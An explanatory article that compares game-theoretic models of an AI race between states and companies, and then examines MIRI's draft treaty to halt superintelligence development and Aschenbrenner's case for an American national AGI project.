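Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after reviewing surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

If both states make the same choice, the leading state wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost, *b* = (1 − *s*)/σ, where *s* is the chance that racing ends safely, here 0.85. Now let *L* be the probability that a state loses when both make the same choice. The formulas in the paper's appendix then reduce to two thresholds for each state:

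- If the rival pauses, pausing is better when *C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*b*)) × *L* − 1.
- If the rival races, pausing is better when *C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*b* − 1) × *L* − 1.

Depending on where *C* falls, the states are in one of four "worlds". In harmony, both pause. In preemption, both race, even if both would prefer a joint pause. In trust, the states face a trust dilemma, in which a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. In subversion, the leading state pauses while the weaker one races to overtake it.

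When two evenly matched states (Δ = 0) are in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), *L* is 0.5, *b* is 1.5, and a state that races alone wins 82% of the time. The first threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.59. The second is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.86. The states are in preemption below the first threshold, in trust between the two, and in harmony above the second. The table shows what one state can expect from each combination of choices at three values of *C*.

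| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | Both race | It pauses, rival races | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Preemption |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony |

In every row, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe is 15%. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the loss is 3, racing is better only if the rival races, and if it is 10, racing is never better.

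Each value of *C* corresponds to a value placed on the rival's dominance in the earlier treaty example. Valuing dominance at 0.5 corresponds to a *C* of 1, because catastrophe is then as far below dominance as dominance is below victory. A value of 0.75 corresponds to a *C* of 3, and 0.9 to a *C* of 9. So an official who thinks life under the rival would be half as good as victory should want to race, while one who thinks it would be nine-tenths as good should want to pause even if the rival races.

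In the trust world, whether a state should pause depends on how likely its rival is to pause. At a cost of 2, a state should pause only if it is at least about 79% confident that the rival will too. That threshold falls to 48% at a cost of 3 and to 3% at a cost of 8. Two advisers who agree on the risk and on a cost of 3 will therefore give opposite advice if one thinks the rival is 60% likely to pause and the other thinks 30%.

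The result also changes when one state has a lead. Suppose the leading state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice (Δ = 0.2). At a cost of 3, this lead moves the states from the trust world to subversion. The leading state can pause whatever its rival does, while the weaker one races because it has so little chance of winning otherwise. People can therefore agree about the danger and still recommend different policies to different countries.

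Greater uncertainty about the race favours pausing because it makes a sprint less certain to win. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for evenly matched states to about 0.76 and 2.16. With σ at 0.1, reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers them to about 0.81 and 5.91.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a higher risk from racing strengthens the case for an agreement to pause but weakens the case for pausing alone. They use only one value for that risk, 15%, but their formulas can be used to calculate the effect of doubling it to 30%. The first threshold falls from 1.59 to 0.58, which makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. The second rises from 8.86 to about 21, which makes a pause harder to justify when the rival is racing. This is because a state in the model gains speed by giving up safety, so a more reckless racer is also faster.

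### Whether fear slows a race

In the oldest of these models, rivalry creates the risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level. Teams also have a level of "enmity", which measures how much they mind another team's success. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

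Suppose there are two teams, neither knows its own capability or the other's, and the full range of capability matters as much as the full range of safety. At an enmity of 1, the teams settle on a safety level that gives a 50% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the chance is zero because neither team gains by reducing safety. With five teams at an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%.

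A high P(doom) may reflect a belief that countries or companies will compete ruthlessly, rather than a belief that AI is inherently hard to control. Someone who expects such competition has a reason to want better relations between the competitors or a joint project. But they may also doubt that either is possible, and prefer that their own side win the race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players who each decide whether to deploy AGI first. If the AGI fails, both suffer the same loss, *D*, regardless of who deployed it. *D* therefore cancels out when a player compares leading with following, so however large the loss is, it gives neither player a reason to let the other go first.

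If a player thinks its own AI would be safer than the rival's, *D* no longer cancels, and fear of catastrophe becomes a reason to hurry. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium", which equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two AIs' chances of being safe. If a player believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's has 70%, the premium is a tenth of *D*, and it doubles if the expected loss from catastrophe doubles.

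Tan's result conflicts with the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, in which a large enough cost makes cooperation stable. Tan explains the difference by timing. The RAND model describes countries before a race begins, when either can still choose restraint. Tan models players already in a race, each of whom assumes the other will accelerate. Cancellation depends on this assumption, since a player who could persuade the rival to wait too would avoid the danger. People's choice between the models will depend on whether they think governments can still stop the race.

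Fudenberg and Koh (2026) get a third result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by letting two companies speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of it, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, pacing is stable, but racing by both at full speed no longer is. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

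The boundaries between these cases depend on how fast safety research advances. In one version of the model, the risk is a constant 0.3 per unit of time whenever AI is ahead of safety. When profits depend strongly on staying ahead (α = 2 and β = 1), the companies race if safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI. At nine-tenths of that speed, only pacing is stable, because a company gives up very little by waiting for safety research to catch up. So optimism about safety research can be a reason to support pacing.

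The models also differ on whether secrecy helps. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two fully hostile teams have a 50% chance of disaster when neither knows its own or its rival's capabilities, and a 67% chance when both know both. Knowing that a rival is close behind encourages the leader to cut corners on safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to what they see, whereas Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once.

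### Limits of the models

Most of these models have only two players. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually increase the danger, though not always when each team knows only its own capability. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder when more states are involved. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes similar work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues on companies, in which splitting an industry's resources among more developers shifts them towards speed. Someone who thinks that only the United States and China matter should therefore be more hopeful about a treaty than someone who expects a dozen serious competitors.

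States also don't make decisions like a single person with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues point out that the United States holds a presidential election every four years, which can reward policies that would harm the country later. A company may want to race when its government would be better off pausing. Citizens may not reason about national advantage at all. None of these models includes the attachment to sovereignty that mattered in the seven-country experiment.

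The payoffs are also invented. Nobody can measure how much worse extinction is than a rival's dominance, so a threshold such as 1.59 is useful only for showing which way a belief shifts the decision. The result also depends on how a model represents a policy. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause is perfectly safe, and one of the two states still goes on to win the race. Such a pause is closer to very careful pacing than to a treaty that stops both states' development for decades, which would remove the chance of victory as well as the fear of defeat.

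*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a simple two-player race. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The player further ahead at the end won a prize. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development, much as the weaker state does in the subversion world. But the risk of a setback fell only on the winner, or on both players if they tied, so the result is weak evidence of how people behave when one player's recklessness could ruin everyone.

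Governments also act on their beliefs about the costs, and those beliefs may be wrong. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks in the same way, and acknowledge that the game would change if they didn't. Under the payoffs in the table above, if one state puts the cost of catastrophe at 1 and its evenly matched rival puts it at 3, the first will race whatever the other does. The second would prefer a mutual pause but has to race because the first will. It would also race if it mistakenly believed that the first state's figure was 1.

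Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and that a pause may therefore be closer to states' interests than critics assume. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes since 2023. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Their evidence shows growing concern, but not how leaders weigh catastrophe against defeat. In their formulas, *C* and *W* affect the decision only through the ratio (1 + *C*)/*W*. If leaders also come to fear defeat more, the ratio may not rise.

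American leaders seem to see a great deal at stake in winning the AI race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump saying in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could start the race it fears by acting as though China had already begun one. An American official who shares their estimate of the danger but not their view of China could still reasonably want to race.

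## Why do some who expect catastrophe want a treaty that halts development?

Supporters of a treaty that halts development often think that nobody could win a race to superintelligence, because whoever built it would lose control of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), claiming that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit where a team published a draft treaty in November 2025.

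Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more risk than governments tolerate from the nuclear industry and is enough to justify a halt, so readers needn't be as certain as Yudkowsky and Soares to support one. But some people who think the risk is high don't want a halt, so a high estimate alone doesn't explain why others do.

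### Five claims behind a halt

A risk can be unacceptable without a halt being the best way to reduce it. The case for a halt needs five claims, and high-risk believers can part ways with its supporters at any of them:

1. Superintelligence built with present methods would escape human control.
2. This is true whoever builds it.
3. Safety research cannot catch up while developers are racing.
4. AI chips are scarce and visible enough for governments to monitor.
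5. The great powers can come to see a halt as in their own interest.

Developers make AI with an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. The argument about control is that nobody can read a model's goals in those numbers or set them directly. Scher and colleagues point out that companies cannot stop users from tricking current models into breaking their rules, which should be a much easier problem. Someone who puts the risk at 15% accepts part of this argument but still expects developers to keep control in most cases, and may prefer to improve those odds without halting development.

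Supporters of a race usually reject the claim that it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead gives a country time to be careful, the danger depends partly on who builds it.

The claim about safety research divides MIRI from some AI companies. Anthropic, for example, has a team working on getting AI to do alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while anything more capable may be too dangerous to trust with it. Anthropic's head, Amodei, favours pacing even though he also believes the risk is high. Scher and colleagues quote him as putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%.

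Alexander doubts that a complete stop could be monitored, because he expects small groups to need less and less hardware to develop AI. Others think no agreement will come in time. Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed superintelligence would arrive even without him.

### What the draft treaty would ban

The draft limits the computation used to train an AI. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what the AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, and measure hardware against the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The table lists the draft's main limits, which Scher and colleagues describe as best guesses that need further study.

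| Limit | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Larger training runs need advance reporting and approval |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | No larger run of further training on an existing model |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | No larger training run of any kind |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

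These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the Strict Threshold. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that threshold. People could keep using those models, and the treaty's technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

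Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of these chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. At that rate, the chips would reach the 10^23 limit on further training in about ten weeks. An unmonitored group could therefore break that limit much more easily than the limit on training a new model.

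The United States and China would run the treaty together as the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. On-site inspectors from both countries would have to approve in writing any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it could start at a data centre.

### How governments would monitor the chips

AI chips are easier to track than software because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine TSMC needs. China's supply chain is growing, but Scher and colleagues still think governments could monitor production.

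Existing chips are harder to deal with. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to register all clusters above the 16-chip limit and move them into declared facilities. Companies could still own the chips and run existing models on them. Inspectors would watch through tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

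A government that wanted to cheat would try to keep some chips out of these facilities. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is very hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the speeds they assume, 1,000 hidden H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about 12 days. That would be a serious breach but not necessarily dangerous, because they set the limit below the level at which they expected 2025 methods to become dangerous.

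The draft relies on sales records, national intelligence services and whistleblowers to catch such projects, and members would offer the whistleblowers asylum. It also allows inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its spies and on what it inferred from the refusal.

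Monitoring is probably harder now than when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in August 2025. It was not obvious to them then that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors would mainly need to detect new training. Models have improved greatly since. Once models can do substantial AI research, inspectors will also have to check what the models are working on, which Scher and colleagues warn could be much more expensive or even impossible.

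### Restricting research

Limits on chips would soon stop working if researchers kept finding ways to train AI with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and a fifth of one after four. An H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so governments would then have to monitor ordinary PCs. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

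The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips or ways of making them. In the most sensitive areas, it would make it illegal to do, publish or teach the work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

To enforce this, governments could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The difficulty depends on how many people could make an important discovery. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, but that millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. They cite as a precedent a 1946 American law that made information about atomic weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered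 it.

### Countries that stay out

A halt limited to the most cautious countries would not last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably reach the same point in a couple of years.

The draft would pressure countries outside the treaty to join. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. With credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers or seize its chips, and as a last resort attack its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate, provided the attack was proportionate and ended once the danger had passed.

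Members would face the same threat, even after leaving. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

These terms are harsher than those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which Scher and colleagues modelled much of the draft. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and built them too. A treaty against superintelligence would fail if even one country built it. Scher and colleagues accept that past treaties show only that governments can agree to such measures, not that the measures would work for AI.

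### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. In mid-2025, they thought neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. The introduction to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's companion website, also acknowledges that the drafters are not policymakers or experts in international law.

Supporters of the treaty expect leaders who understand the danger to act on it. The Argument's poll gives some reason to doubt this, since most voters who expected extinction did not treat AI as a top issue. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss. It also describes a gradual route to the treaty. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, then set up secure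 communication channels and tell each other about major training runs. They would negotiate binding limits only later.

Something like the early stages may have begun. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but it uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had been launched, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

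Such talks could lead to a treaty, or just make a race less dangerous. A week before the announcement, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, argued that the two countries had plenty to discuss even though neither was ready to slow down. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem.

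### The Statement on Superintelligence

A much less detailed proposal has attracted far more support. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports building it. The institute released it on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported, and it has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories include Hinton, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

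Signatories disagree about what they signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as a call for a global ban rather than the temporary pause that a 2023 open letter had proposed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The text supports either reading because it doesn't mention a treaty, a limit on computation or a means of enforcement.

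It is also hard to infer someone's P(doom) from their signature, because the introduction to the statement mentions unemployment, lost freedoms and threats to national security as well as extinction. The condition of public support is separate from safety, so someone who considered superintelligence perfectly safe could still want a ban until most people agreed to have it built.

Scher and colleagues suggest more demanding conditions for ending a halt. Alignment researchers should first have a years-long record of success and agree on which methods work. Governments should also have strong controls against misuse, and development should resume in a project that the whole world can monitor. Scher and colleagues think meeting these conditions could take decades.

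### A halt compared with the alternatives

Before drafting the treaty, Barnett and Scher, two members of the MIRI team, compared a halt with other strategies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes four possible futures. In the one they favour, countries build an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI everywhere, and eventually use it. In the other three, the United States runs a national project to dominate AI, governments leave companies mostly alone, or rival powers hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The table shows how Barnett and Scher rate the danger in each.

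| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A halt is never worse than the alternatives in these ratings, but its advantage depends on the danger. It is clearly better for avoiding loss of control and war. It does no better against misuse than a national project or the threat of sabotage, since all three would keep powerful AI away from terrorists. It ties with two of the three alternatives on lasting tyranny. Someone whose P(doom) comes mostly from misuse could therefore agree with every rating and have no strong reason to prefer a halt.

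The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and the comparison favours the halt in one respect. They define the halt as a moratorium that countries actually enforce, so its low ratings apply only if it succeeds. They list "difficult to implement" as a disadvantage but leave the chance of failure out of the ratings, although the choice between a race and a treaty in the earlier example depended on that chance.

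Barnett and Scher list the assumptions that would change their plans if they turned out to be wrong. Among them are:

- Countries can reach and enforce an agreement on a long halt.
- AI that could cause a catastrophe will arrive within years or decades, and will go from roughly human to superhuman ability in less than ten years.
- Alignment is a hard technical problem.
- Defences will often fail against weapons developed with AI, especially biological ones.
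- China will notice and respond if the United States tries to build superintelligence, and might threaten war.
- It would be about equally bad for China or the United States to build superintelligence first, because it would probably be misaligned and kill everyone.

Only some of these assumptions are about how dangerous AI is. Those about enforcement and China's response concern governments, and people with the same P(doom) can disagree about them completely. The last assumption matters most for the choice between a treaty and a race, because it makes no difference who wins the race if everyone dies either way.

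### Objections and replies

Some objections to a halt are also reasons to think catastrophe less likely, such as the claims that AI will solve alignment for us or that society can defend itself against AI-made weapons. But someone who expects catastrophe can accept that a treaty would miss secret projects, create a tyranny, delay benefits or reward those who cheat without lowering their estimate of the risk.

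One objection to a treaty is that a secret project might find a way to build superintelligence with few chips. Scher and colleagues reply that, for this reason, the treaty must restrict research as well as hardware, and countries should agree to it soon. They concede that progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, and another such discovery could come with little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might hardly need specialised chips. Someone who accepts this objection expects a treaty to reduce the risk less than its supporters hope, and should raise their P(doom) if they had assumed a successful treaty when estimating it.

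The treaty could make its enforcers tyrannical, because it would concentrate chips in monitored facilities and put researchers under surveillance. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might also explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They accept that officials could abuse these powers but think the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might otherwise control the first superintelligence. They propose to reduce the risk of abuse with narrowly defined powers, transparency and shared control.

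The veto would protect the United States and China from the new body, but other countries would have much less protection. They could recommend amendments, but the two founding powers could ignore their recommendations. The Executive Council would review any military action, but because it decides by consensus, either founder could block a ruling against itself. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely, and who counts permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe, could reasonably think the treaty adds to the risk.

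Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would mean losing useful AI and the American lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. But they argue that people could keep today's AI and continue to develop specialised tools, including medical ones. Whether this is enough depends on how long the halt lasts and whose lives count.

Suppose, very optimistically, that a safe superintelligence would end all death from disease, accident and old age. About 60 million people die each year, so each year of delay would mean about that many more deaths. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today equals 800 million expected deaths. A halt that removed this risk entirely would save lives on balance only if it lasted less than about 13 years. At a 25% risk, the limit would be about 33 years. But someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent could accept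 a halt of centuries at either level of risk.

If most countries stop, one that continues in secret could gain a decisive lead. Scher and colleagues reply that it would gain nothing, because the superintelligence it built would kill its own people too. But a government that thought it could control superintelligence would still see a halt as an opportunity, and Scher and colleagues want military force to be available for that case.

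They also foresee a harder choice for governments that have complied with the treaty. If leaders suspected a secret project they could not find, they might have to decide whether keeping the treaty was still safer than abandoning it and building superintelligence themselves. A leader could choose either course without changing their estimate of how dangerous superintelligence is.

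## Why do others who fear catastrophe want a national project or a decisive lead?

Someone who expects a rival to cheat on a treaty may decide that their own country should build superintelligence first. This view combines two positions that people often treat as one. Supporters of a national AGI project care about who builds the technology. They want the government to guard the research against spies, stop companies from racing each other, and have the authority to order a delay. Supporters of a race to a decisive lead want their country to get there first because they think the winner will be able to dictate terms to everyone else.

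Someone can want a national project without wanting a decisive lead, or the reverse. A government could take over AI development to slow it down, and a country could seek a decisive lead by leaving its companies alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner wants both, and made the best-known case for them in Situational Awareness, a series of essays published in June 2024.

### A lead of months

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from the prediction that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a hundred million copies of it will make a decade's worth of AI progress in a year. He expects superintelligence to follow soon after and compress a century of military advances into less than a decade.

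Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a technological lead can decide a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition had no clear advantage in troops or tanks, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, because swarms of tiny drones could find and sabotage those weapons. If AI improves fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

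Fast progress is therefore a reason to race. If AI improved slowly, a country that fell six months behind would lose little because it could catch up. But if AI could go from human-level to far more capable in those six months, the country might never recover.

Aschenbrenner also thinks China could win. In 2024 he judged that it could already make good enough chips, though at a higher cost. He thought China would find it easier than the United States to power the largest data centres, because in ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. American companies had better methods, but he expected Chinese spies to steal them.

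### Why Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" because leaders who believe in superintelligence enough to fear it will also see how much power it would give their country. Leaders who fear it more will therefore be more tempted to cheat on a treaty.

He contrasts such a treaty with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A ban on superintelligence would be more like cutting both arsenals to zero, where a country that cheated could quickly overpower the other. A person can accept this argument whatever their P(doom), provided they think the cheating country would expect to control what it built.

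In the "Superalignment" chapter (IIIc) of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls controlling AI an unsolved but solvable problem. He warns that failure "could easily be catastrophic" and adds, "I am not a doomer." He wants a lead that provides a safety margin, which depends on the lead's size. He thinks a two-month lead would be too short to allow a pause, while a country two years ahead could delay for six months at a critical point or move much of its computing power to safety research.

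None of this is an estimate of P(doom), but it is hard to reconcile with a risk of 1% or less. Aschenbrenner also fears a permanent dictatorship and new weapons of mass death. He calls the weapons the greatest existential risk from AGI on the historical view. If all of these outcomes count as doom, he probably believes the risk is high, even though he rejects the usual label for people who do.

### Why a government should run it

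In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner says he would almost never support this much government involvement in an industry, but he makes an exception for superintelligence, mainly because of spies. If Chinese intelligence made stealing a model its top priority, he thinks no company could stop it without strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and help from American intelligence agencies. Theft would also undo a careful developer's work on safety, since everyone would then depend on how careful the thief was. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which also argues for a national project, says Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies already.

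A single project could also decide to slow down. Competing companies would have to agree on a delay, and Aschenbrenner expects at least some of them to put speed ahead of safety. He doubts that regulation could replace a project, because officials would have to make life-or-death decisions in a year when the situation changed every week.

Aschenbrenner also fears that a chief executive who controlled superintelligence could overthrow the government. Scott Alexander doubted that a company's staff would let this happen, but Aschenbrenner expects AI to have replaced most of them by then. He trusts the government more because laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have for centuries kept the American military from seizing power, even though it has the means.

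His project would not require the government to nationalise the companies. They might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with a few hundred core researchers in a secure location. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders, since Congress knew nothing of the original Manhattan Project. He expected some kind of project by 2027 or 2028, and says he is mainly forecasting one. But he also calls a project the only sane option, though he admits he isn't confident the government would run it well.

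In the last step of Aschenbrenner's plan, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer its rivals a deal. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted safety rules and gave up its own attempt to build superintelligence. So Aschenbrenner wants an international agreement, but only after the United States is strong enough to set the terms.

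### Where supporters of a race and a halt disagree

Amadori and colleagues distinguish the "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first country to build superintelligence will overpower all others, from the "extinction doctrine", the belief that people will lose control of superintelligence. People who hold either doctrine largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become. They also agree that nobody could contain a superintelligence with aims opposed to its operators'. They disagree about whether developers will learn to give it the right aims in time.

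This disagreement affects how much it matters who wins. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 20% still expects the builder to keep control four times out of five, and in those cases it matters enormously who the builder is. Someone who puts the chance at 95% expects the builder's identity to matter only one time in twenty. Both think the risk is high, but the first has much more reason to care who wins.

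Amadori and colleagues find that many experts hedge between the two doctrines. They also find that supporters of a race generally believe racing improves the democracies' chances of winning, but don't confidently predict that the democracies will win.

### The recommendation to Congress

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Katzke and Futerman 2024). A month later, in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman judged that this approach had not yet had much influence on American military or industrial policy. The dominant view in Washington was that the United States should keep a general technological advantage over China, which doesn't require a project to build superintelligence.

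The idea of a race has since gained more support than the idea of a national project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. By September 2026, two of the most senior Republicans in Washington were describing a race that private companies would run.

### What Johnson and Bessent want

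House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on 13 September 2026 that Congress should not impose an emergency moratorium on AI because "China will overlap us", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Two days later he said AI companies "can self-regulate", as Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reported. He wanted independent auditors and expected Presidents Trump and Xi to make commitments to each other, but rejected an international agency to regulate AI.

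On 29 September, the heads of leading AI companies met Trump at the White House and signed voluntary safety commitments. In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), a transcript from his office, Johnson calls for a balance between the benefits of AI, safety and "maintaining our edge over China", and says that consensus in Congress has been elusive. Aschenbrenner had predicted that by about 2026 or 2027, officials would be asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The meeting showed that the White House was paying attention, but the companies signed commitments rather than merging.

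Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described much higher stakes in early September, saying "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race and that nothing else would matter if it pulled away, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

But Bessent's plan for winning is very different from Aschenbrenner's. Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, reports that Bessent told Congress the US should develop more open-source AI, which anyone can download and use. Chinese companies were already copying closed American models by training their own models on the output. Aschenbrenner wants to keep the most advanced research secret, and warns that open-sourcing everything would give China free access to American superintelligence.

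These statements don't show that either man believes the risk of catastrophe is high. Johnson gave no odds of catastrophe, and the harm he described was to national security if the United States lost its lead. His use of the White House's term "super intelligence" doesn't show that he expects AI to surpass people.

Bessent is harder to classify. The catastrophe he describes as "no day after tomorrow" is defeat by China, not loss of control. In June he had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). There he ranked the dangers without saying how likely any of them is.

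In October, Bessent criticised AI "alarmism" but also said that the United States would propose a system for warning China about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). The dialogue with China lets the two governments compare how they test advanced models before release, but it includes no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). These steps suggest that he takes some AI risks seriously, but they would make sense at almost any P(doom).

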